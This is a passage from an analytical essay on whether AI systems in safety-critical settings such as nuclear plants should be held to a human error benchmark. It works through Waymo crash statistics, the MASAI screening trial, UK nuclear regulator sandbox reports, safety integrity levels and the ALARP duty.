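Three serious crashes are a small number, but chance can't explain the gap. A count of three has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 crashes would be 85% below the human figure. The data provide much weaker evidence about deaths alone. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million vehicle miles, so average drivers would be expected to have only about three fatalities over this distance.

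Waymo's researchers make several choices when they build the human benchmark, some of which favor Waymo and some of which don't. They start with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and divide by the miles people drove. They then give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix, so a car with three such crashes per million miles would be much safer than human drivers in San Francisco but more dangerous than those in Phoenix.

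Human drivers often don't report crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report even the slightest contact. The US road safety agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. They don't adjust the human rates for airbag crashes or serious injuries, so human drivers probably look slightly safer than they are in those categories.

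Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms a severe injury or a death. If it can't get the report in time, it lists the case as unknown. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as a collision behind it if it braked suddenly. Police data on human drivers leave out such crashes too.

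Waymo acknowledges that the available data don't allow a perfect comparison. It also runs the comparison itself, but it publishes a list of the crashes so that others can repeat the analysis.

The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is more lenient than the standard in the UK Act. Waymo's margin is wide enough that the difference may not matter. If careful and competent drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average driver, Waymo would still have about 64% fewer than they do.

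Waymo's mix of crashes also differs from that of average drivers. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that average drivers would have had. The difference was much smaller for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 for Waymo and 169 for average drivers, and these make up about half of Waymo's total. The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault, and in many of the rear-end crashes another driver may have hit the Waymo from behind.

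Crash counts avoid some of the problems with comparing error rates. They leave out any driver, human or Waymo, that drifts out of a lane and corrects in time, so both figures already account for recovery. Separate counts for serious and minor injuries also show whether the machine's mistakes do more harm.

But crash evidence arrives late. A company would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether its cars are ready, then uses their crash record as a check afterward. A nuclear plant could never collect such a record for an action required once every ten years.

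### No worse than two radiologists

Medical researchers use non-inferiority trials to test whether a new method is "no worse" than the old one. Before the trial begins, they set a non-inferiority margin, which is how much worse the new method could be and still be acceptable. If the margin is 20%, the new method passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of failure rates (new divided by old) is below 1.2.

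MASAI, a Swedish trial that reported its main result in early 2026, compared breast cancer screening with and without AI. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each scan, as is usual in European screening. In the other, an AI system scored each scan for risk. Two radiologists read the scans with the highest scores, and one read the rest. The AI group required about 44% fewer readings.

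The main measure of failure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI group passed because the upper bound was just below the limit of 1.2.

The trial would have had too little data to pass if the two groups had done equally well. With about 88 interval cancers in each group, the confidence interval would have reached 1.35, too high to rule out that the AI made screening 20% worse.

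The same problem affects the human benchmark. If an AI system errs exactly as often as the operators, no finite test can prove that its error rate is no higher than theirs. The plant has to allow some margin, m. For an 80% chance of passing when the two are equally good, each side must make about this many errors:

errors needed = 2 × [2.8 / ln(1 + m)]²

With a margin of 20%, this comes to about 470 errors each for the operators and the AI. At one error per thousand selections, each would have to make about 470,000 selections. With a margin of 100%, which lets the AI err up to twice as often, about 33,000 selections each would be enough. Testing the AI against a fixed figure from a table takes fewer trials, but only because it treats the human figure as exact.

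Choosing the margin also means deciding how much extra harm to risk. MASAI's margin was 20% of the control group's rate, or about 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women. In return for less work for radiologists, the researchers were prepared to call the AI method no worse if they could rule out an increase larger than that. The HRA tables contain no guidance on how to make this choice.

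MASAI compared a screening program that uses AI with one that doesn't, and measured failures that matter to patients. At least one radiologist read every scan, so it did not test an AI on its own against a person. A plant would need the same kind of comparison, between working with and without AI, if an AI were to advise its operators.

### Inspecting welds and sorting waste

Nuclear regulators have come closest to using a human benchmark in inspection work. In 2023 the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency ran a "sandbox", a series of workshops in which regulators and companies discussed what evidence a proposed use of AI would need. One proposal was a system to help find defects in a plant's structures.

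According to ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, human inspectors supported by modeling have about a 90% chance of detecting a defect, so they miss about one in ten. That is a hundred times the familiar human error probability of one in a thousand. The AI could either recommend parts for inspection or decide that some parts need no inspection, in which case nobody would look at the parts it wrongly cleared.

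A second sandbox produced a definite target. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a plan by Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station to use AI on radiographs of welds. One AI component would find defects, and another would decide which of them need action. A radiographer would review every film with a defect that needs action, but only a sample of the films the AI had cleared. The target, which is the current industry standard, is a 90% probability of detecting the defects that need action, shown with 95% confidence.

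People read these radiographs now, so the 90% target is in practice a human benchmark. It is far easier to test than a human error probability of one in a thousand. A system meets the target if it finds 29 of 29 defects, or 45 of 46. The two components work in sequence, so each has to be right about 95% of the time for the pair to reach 90%.

The target covers only missed defects. The developers train and test their models only on images of defects, so their test can't show how often the system would reject a sound weld. A system that rejected every weld would score 100%. ONR notes that false alarms cause unnecessary rework while missed defects are a safety risk, and that developers have to balance the two when they write the requirements.

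The plant could also do better than match the radiographer's detection rate by having both a radiographer and the AI examine every film. If each found 90% of the defects and their misses were independent, together they would find 99%. The plan gives up most of this gain to save radiographers' time. ONR's report puts the system's benefit at about £20 million for a typical new plant.

In waste sorting, the human standard is much higher. Operators pick out certain items by eye and check them with gamma detectors, and this process has had no misconsignments (items sent to the wrong category of waste). The AI that would replace the visual step currently detects about 80% of the items. Its developers want faster sorting, still with no misconsignments.

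A gamma detector would check the items the AI picks out. If it checks only those, it will catch the AI's false alarms but not the items the AI overlooks, so the system will need another safeguard to match the operators. The operators' record of zero errors also doesn't prove that their error rate is zero. If they had sorted 1,000 items without a mistake, their true rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

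A third system would judge how runny waste sludge is by analyzing video of falling drops, and advise operators how much to put in each storage container. Its preliminary target is to be right about at least two drops in every set of three. If it were right about 80% of drops, and its errors were independent, it would meet the target in about 90% of sets. The developers don't appear to have based this target on how well people judge the sludge.

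ONR found no fundamental reason why these systems would be incompatible with existing regulation, but stressed that the report is not a formal regulatory position. When it announced the findings, ONR said a separate regulatory team would make any decisions about actual systems.

### No credit for the AI's reliability

A developer's target for detecting defects differs from a reliability figure in a plant's safety case, the argument an operator makes to show that the plant is safe. Participants in the 2023 workshops did not think it possible to put a number on the reliability of an AI component, and thought that trying to do so "could drive the wrong behaviours". Where a failure could have significant consequences, ONR and the Environment Agency suggest that the operator assume the AI will fail and set its probability of failure to 1.

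This rules out a human benchmark. In the switch example, an AI slightly better than the operator gave one accident in 12,500 years. If the analyst sets the AI's failure probability to 1, the same calculation gives an accident every time the plant needs the action, or once every ten years, unless another safeguard prevents it. That safeguard would have to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands to restore the rate with a human operator, one accident in 10,000 years.

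The workshops' other case, a robot that handles radioactive material inside a sealed glovebox, provides a possible example of such a safeguard. Participants suggested replacing the glovebox with a container strong enough to withstand any force the robot's arm could exert. The AI could then make many more mistakes without releasing radioactive material.

The assumption of certain failure is deliberately cautious, and ONR and the Environment Agency intended it to apply only until better methods of assessing AI are available. Three years later, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for ONR by the safety consultancy Adelard, concludes that developers still cannot show that AI components are as reliable as regulators expect conventional technology to be.

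Adelard gives several reasons. Developers usually can't specify the right output for every input, so it may be unclear what counts as a failure. A model may also fail on an input that lies between two it handled correctly, which makes it risky to generalize from a limited set of tests. And retraining a model to fix one error can change its behavior on any input, so each new version needs a full set of tests.

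The argument about generalizing from tests is stronger against a claim that a system always works than against a claim about its error rate. If a developer tests 3,000 inputs drawn at random from real plant conditions and finds no errors, the error rate in those conditions is probably below one in a thousand, however erratic the model is between the tested inputs. Getting the right sample is difficult because, as Adelard points out, faults and sensor failures make up a tiny fraction of real plant data, yet the plant often relies most on the AI when they occur.

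Adelard describes three arguments that could justify using an AI component:

- The plant can tolerate the AI's failures.
- Other equipment or people will prevent its failures from causing harm.
- The AI removes bigger risks than it adds.

A human operator's error rate could support the third argument. A company could show that the AI makes fewer mistakes than people do, or that it makes about as many but reduces their exposure to radiation. But Adelard thinks a marginal improvement on some inputs is unlikely to be enough, partly because UK operators must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

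Adelard compares the reliability of AI components mainly with that of conventional hardware and software, which engineers expect to be far more reliable than people. Bye similarly writes that an AI that is right 94% of the time may be good enough elsewhere, but that nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. Bye gives no source for this figure and doesn't say whether it is per action, per hour or per year.

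If Bye's figure is per action, it is 1,000 times stricter than the familiar human error probability (HEP), and hardly any operator could meet it. It makes more sense for a whole system than for a single component. For example, if an operator errs once in 1,000 demands and an independent automatic shutdown system fails once in 1,000 demands, both fail once in a million demands.

An AI with the operator's error rate could fit into the same system if the shutdown didn't depend on the AI at all. Bye similarly says that the safety claim may rest on the traditional systems around an AI. If the figure applied to the AI alone, its developers would need about three million error-free trials to support it.

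No regulator appears to have accepted an HEP as the target for an AI system. The 90% detection target for welds is perhaps the closest equivalent in the nuclear industry, but it is an inspection standard that does not come from the HRA tables, and ONR has discussed it without approving any system that meets it. Adelard mentions HRA only as a way of studying the people who work with AI. Even that use is harder with AI, because the analyst needs an accurate description of how the system behaves and clear criteria for success and failure, which AI developers often can't supply.

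## Whether matching the operator is enough

If an AI system errs exactly as often as the operator it replaces, and its errors do no more harm, the plant's risk stays the same. Premise 4 of the argument for the human benchmark is that this risk is acceptable. Measuring error rates cannot establish that, because someone has to decide how much risk is too much.

Most of the debate has been about self-driving cars. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent list proposals that range from making the cars as safe as human drivers to making them 100 times as safe. They add that the claims for large multiples lack a scientific basis.

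### Equal risk is enough

The simplest argument for parity is that by refusing an AI as good as its operator, a plant prevents no accidents and loses the AI's other benefits, such as lower costs or less radiation exposure for staff.

Chauncey Starr made a more general argument in 1969. He assumed that society has already found a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of established technologies. A new technology is then acceptable if it is no riskier than an existing one with similar benefits. Many people in the car industry similarly ask for a "positive risk balance", meaning that an automated car should be at least as safe as a human-driven one. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes this approach as common but not universal.

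Starr's assumption is doubtful, since people may put up with a risk only because they have no better option. Liu and colleagues asked people in South Korea what risk of death from human-driven cars they would accept. Half would accept about one death a year per 100,000 people, but the actual rate was more than eight times as high. These people presumably still use the roads. An automated car that matched human drivers would preserve a risk that many of them consider too high.

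Equal totals can also hide a change in who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, cite the example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but pedestrians could reasonably object. Similarly, an AI at a plant might reduce the risk to workers while increasing the risk to people who live nearby.

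An equal error rate per action also does not guarantee an equal number of errors. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman points out that cheap automated rides could increase the distance people travel, and therefore the number of deaths. Similarly, if an AI made a valve operation cheaper and a plant did it twice as often, the same error probability would produce twice as many errors. Koopman therefore treats parity as one of several minimum requirements. Once a car meets all of them, the hope of making it safer is no reason to keep it off the road.

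### Releasing a slightly better machine early

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, makes the best-known case for releasing automated cars early. It compares a policy of allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates the number of deaths each year with and without automated cars. Users supply the assumptions about how quickly automated cars will spread and improve, how much people will drive, how much safer human-driven cars will become and whether older automated cars can be upgraded.

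The researchers examined 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them:

| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point, compared with the average driver | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Cars are about 90% safer | By 2035 | By 2040 |
| Automated cars account for 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
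| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios, and in the short run in most of them.

The first cars contribute very little to these totals. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer had done a tenth of the driving, they would have prevented about 370 of those deaths. Cars that were 90% safer and did 80% of the driving would have prevented about 26,600. Early release helps mainly by bringing about the second situation sooner. In the two scenarios above, early release means that cars become 90% safer only about five years sooner, but sales start 20 years sooner. Because people replace their cars slowly, much of the gain comes from that head start in sales.

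The two researchers found that waiting would cause no extra deaths only if the cars could improve quickly without widespread use, which they considered implausible. That looks less implausible now, because by June 2026 Waymo's cars had about 82% fewer injury crashes than average drivers, after driving roughly 0.01% of the distance that Americans drive in a year. But that record comes from only five areas, and the cars may need much more experience elsewhere.

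It would also be hard to tell when a car had become 10% safer. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that developers would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate a car's safety. The US rate is about one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, a car that was 10% safer would have to drive about 44 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it was safer at all. That is about 160 times Waymo's total.

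Koopman and Widen object that, under such arguments, people on the road today may have to accept more risk for the sake of people in the future, who may never get the promised benefit. This objection is weak against a car that is truly 10% safer from the start, but much stronger if the developer is wrong about the 10%, or if someone uses the same reasoning to justify releasing a car that is still worse than human drivers.

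Kalra also worried that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry and cost more lives than any other outcome. Kalra thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was a co-founder of the robotics company Nuro, and says that this had no influence on the report.)

The case for early release is weaker for a nuclear plant. If 1,000 plants each need an emergency action once every ten years, there are only 100 real cases a year. An AI with an error probability of 0.001 would average one error every ten years across all the plants, so its developers would learn very little from using it. They would learn far more from simulators, which they could use before release.

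### Demanding a machine several times safer

Surveys suggest that much of the public wants more than parity. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China, and the later study by Liu, Wang and Vincent added 549 in South Korea. Nobody had to say how many times safer a self-driving car should be. Instead, each person rated a series of risks, such as one death a year per 10,000 people, as acceptable or not. Half the participants thought the risks came from human-driven cars and half from self-driving cars. The researchers then compared the risks that equal shares of the two groups would accept. These are the average ratios:

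| Type of harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

Liu and colleagues summarize the results for deaths by saying that people require self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars. To check this, they told 120 young Koreans about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. These participants were about as willing to ride in it as an earlier group had been to ride with an average human driver. The samples don't represent either country, and people often struggle with very small probabilities, so the exact multiples are uncertain.

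In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) surveyed national samples of Americans. In the first survey, of 1,745 people, only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. If people behaved this way, few would ride in the cars under RAND's early release. In the third study, run online with 1,925 people, participants on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers. They also wanted a human taxi driver to be safer than 68%, so much of the demand for above-average safety was not specific to machines.

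#### Bias or good sense

Shariff and colleagues attribute these demands largely to two biases. First, people overrate their own driving. In their second survey, half the respondents thought they were safer than at least 76% of drivers. Second, people show algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it is as good as a person.

But overconfidence doesn't seem to explain the demands on machines. When the researchers told participants about this bias, the average self-rating fell from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. The participants then demanded less of human taxi drivers but not significantly less of self-driving cars.

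Some drivers also have a good reason to want more than a 10% improvement. A minority of dangerous drivers pushes up the mean crash rate, so most drivers can be safer than the mean. A car 10% safer than the mean would still crash about 1.4 times as often as the careful drivers in the earlier illustration.

Loss of control is another possible reason, and it could explain people's preference when they compare a self-driving car with driving themselves. It can't easily explain why they prefer a human taxi driver to an equally safe machine, since a passenger controls neither. Liu and colleagues found that lower trust accounted for the lower acceptance of risk.

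Distrust can be reasonable when nobody has proved the safety figure. Suppose a person thinks there is a one in three chance that a new machine is ten times as dangerous as its developer says. The expected risk is then (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 10) = 4 times the stated one. This person would want the stated risk to be a quarter of the human risk, which is close to the multiple in the surveys. This demand should shrink as evidence accumulates, but one based on dislike of machines might not.

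People may also worry about who will be responsible for a crash. A machine five times as safe would cause fewer crashes but still leave the remaining victims unsure whom to hold responsible. Clear liability rules would address that uncertainty better. A German government ethics commission proposed making manufacturers, rather than the people in the car, responsible for the safety of automated driving.

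The surveys therefore support a safety margin when evidence about a machine is limited, but they don't establish that the margin should be a factor of five. Requiring a fixed multiple could also lead to deaths by delaying a machine that is already three times as safe as people. For an AI operator, a factor of five would lower the target from 0.001 to 0.0002 and raise the number of error-free trials needed from about 3,000 to 15,000. Whether that target is strict enough, or far stricter than necessary, depends on what happens in the plant after an error.

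### Working back from the plant's risk

A plant can tolerate an operator who errs once in 1,000 attempts if interlocks, procedures and colleagues usually stop the error from causing an accident. This suggests basing the AI's target on the accident frequency the plant can tolerate, without using the operator's error rate. The analyst works back from that frequency to the error probability that would keep accidents within it.

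Suppose a plant needs an operator to open a valve once every ten years, and failing to open it can cause an accident. The owner has to keep such accidents to at most one every 100,000 years. The analyst draws a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that would cause it. With no other protection, the operator's error is enough to cause the accident. If the plant also has an automatic backup valve and a colleague who checks the operator's work, all three have to fail.

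If the failures are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Let F be the tolerable accident frequency, d the frequency with which the plant needs the action, and b₁ and b₂ the failure probabilities of the two barriers. Then:

highest tolerable error probability = F / (d × b₁ × b₂)

If each barrier fails once in 100 times, the results are:

| Independent barriers | Highest tolerable error probability | Accidents if the operator's error probability is 0.001 |
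|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | One in 10,000 years |
| One | 0.01 | One in 1 million years |
| Two | 1 | One in 100 million years |

An error probability of 0.001 is ten times too high with no barriers and 1,000 times lower than necessary with two. Even if an AI failed every time, the two barriers alone would keep accidents to one in 100,000 years, so a plant that has them could satisfy the ONR's cautious assumption that an AI component will fail.

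This margin depends on the barriers remaining in place and independent. If the AI replaces the colleague as well as the operator, only one barrier is left, and the highest tolerable error probability falls from 1 to 0.01. If instead one in ten of the AI's errors comes from a false reading that also defeats both barriers, an error probability of 0.001 would lead to an accident about once in 100,000 years, leaving no margin. Adelard therefore recommends examining the entire system around an AI before analyzing the AI component.

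Unlike the human benchmark, the method requires someone to state openly how many accidents are tolerable, which is a weakness. Its answer is also only as good as the estimates for the barriers, some of which are themselves human error probabilities. It could also approve a very poor AI. Even with two good barriers, a plant would be unwise to use an AI that failed every time, because every demand would leave the plant relying on its last defenses.

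### The bands for automatic safety functions

Engineers already set targets this way for automatic equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. The international standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of failure probabilities. The ILO Encyclopaedia explains that engineers set the required level after analyzing the plant's hazards and risks.

The ranges below come from the instrument maker PR electronics. The last column shows where some of the human error probabilities from earlier sections fall in these ranges.

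| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Human figures in the same band, per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Crew's response to the leak emergency: 0.073 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Simple practised action: 0.001; generator left on manual, no checker: 0.009 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Generator left on manual despite a checker: 0.00054 |
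| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Directing someone to get information: 0.00006 |

Each band includes its lower limit but not its upper one, so an error probability of exactly 0.001 is at the best end of SIL 2. An operator doing a simple, practised action is therefore about as reliable as a moderately good automatic safety function. In the valve example, the plant with no barriers would need equipment at the best end of SIL 3.

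The probabilities per demand apply to functions that a plant needs no more than once a year, according to the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs. Engineers use the hourly rates for functions needed more often, and people do worse by that measure. An operator who takes ten actions a day with an error probability of 0.001 makes about 0.0004 errors per hour. If one error in 100 is dangerous, that is about four dangerous errors in a million hours, which puts the operator, and any AI that only matched the operator, in SIL 1.

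A good test result is not enough to earn a SIL. According to IEC (2022), safety integrity covers systematic failures, such as those caused by software, as well as random hardware failures. The standard also bars engineers from claiming that an ordinary control system, not designed to meet the standard, will have fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. This limit would presumably apply to an AI that ran the plant's controls if its developers had not followed the standard, however few errors it made in testing.

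### When a cheap improvement exists

UK law adds a duty that an AI system can't satisfy just by matching a human operator or meeting a fixed target. A nuclear operator must show that it has reduced risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Since a 1949 case about a coal mine, English courts have taken this to mean that an employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A system that matches a human operator may therefore still fall short if a cheap improvement is available.

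Suppose an AI with an error probability of 0.001 replaces the operator in the valve example. The accident would cost £1 billion, the plant has 40 years left to run, and a software check costing £5,000 would halve the AI's error rate. With one barrier, the expected loss over those 40 years is £40,000, so the check would save £20,000 and the plant should install it. With two barriers, the expected loss is £400 and the check would save £200. The check would then cost 25 times its benefit, which would probably count as grossly disproportionate.

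Both plants were already within the tolerable limit, and the AI matched the operator in both, but the duty requires an improvement in one and probably not in the other. The duty can also favor the AI, because ONR allows a company to consider all the relevant risks over a plant's lifetime in its safety case. The company could therefore count a reduction in workers' exposure to radiation.

The duty also applies while people are still learning how an AI behaves. ONR accepts that a new technology may temporarily increase uncertainty, but expects the risk to stay tolerable throughout. It suggests extra protection may be appropriate during commissioning and early operation. This resembles the safety margin that people wanted in the public surveys, except that in a plant the margin can come from a second barrier instead of a better AI.

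A fixed human figure also goes out of date. If better displays and training halve operators' error probability from 0.001 over ten years, an AI that just meets the old target will err twice as often as human operators would. Human performance can get worse too. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) reports that US road deaths rose from about 36,100 in 2019 to more than 40,000 a year in 2021–2023, before falling to an estimated 36,640 in 2025. Unless changes in the distance driven account for the difference, a car required to match human drivers would have faced an easier target in the worst of those years than in 2019 or 2025.

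At a plant that has used AI for many years, there may be no practised operators left whose error rates can be measured. ONR expects that some new techniques will in time become recognized good practice. If other plants had by then installed AI systems that erred one time in 10,000, a plant whose AI still erred one time in 1,000 would have to explain why matching them was not reasonably practicable.
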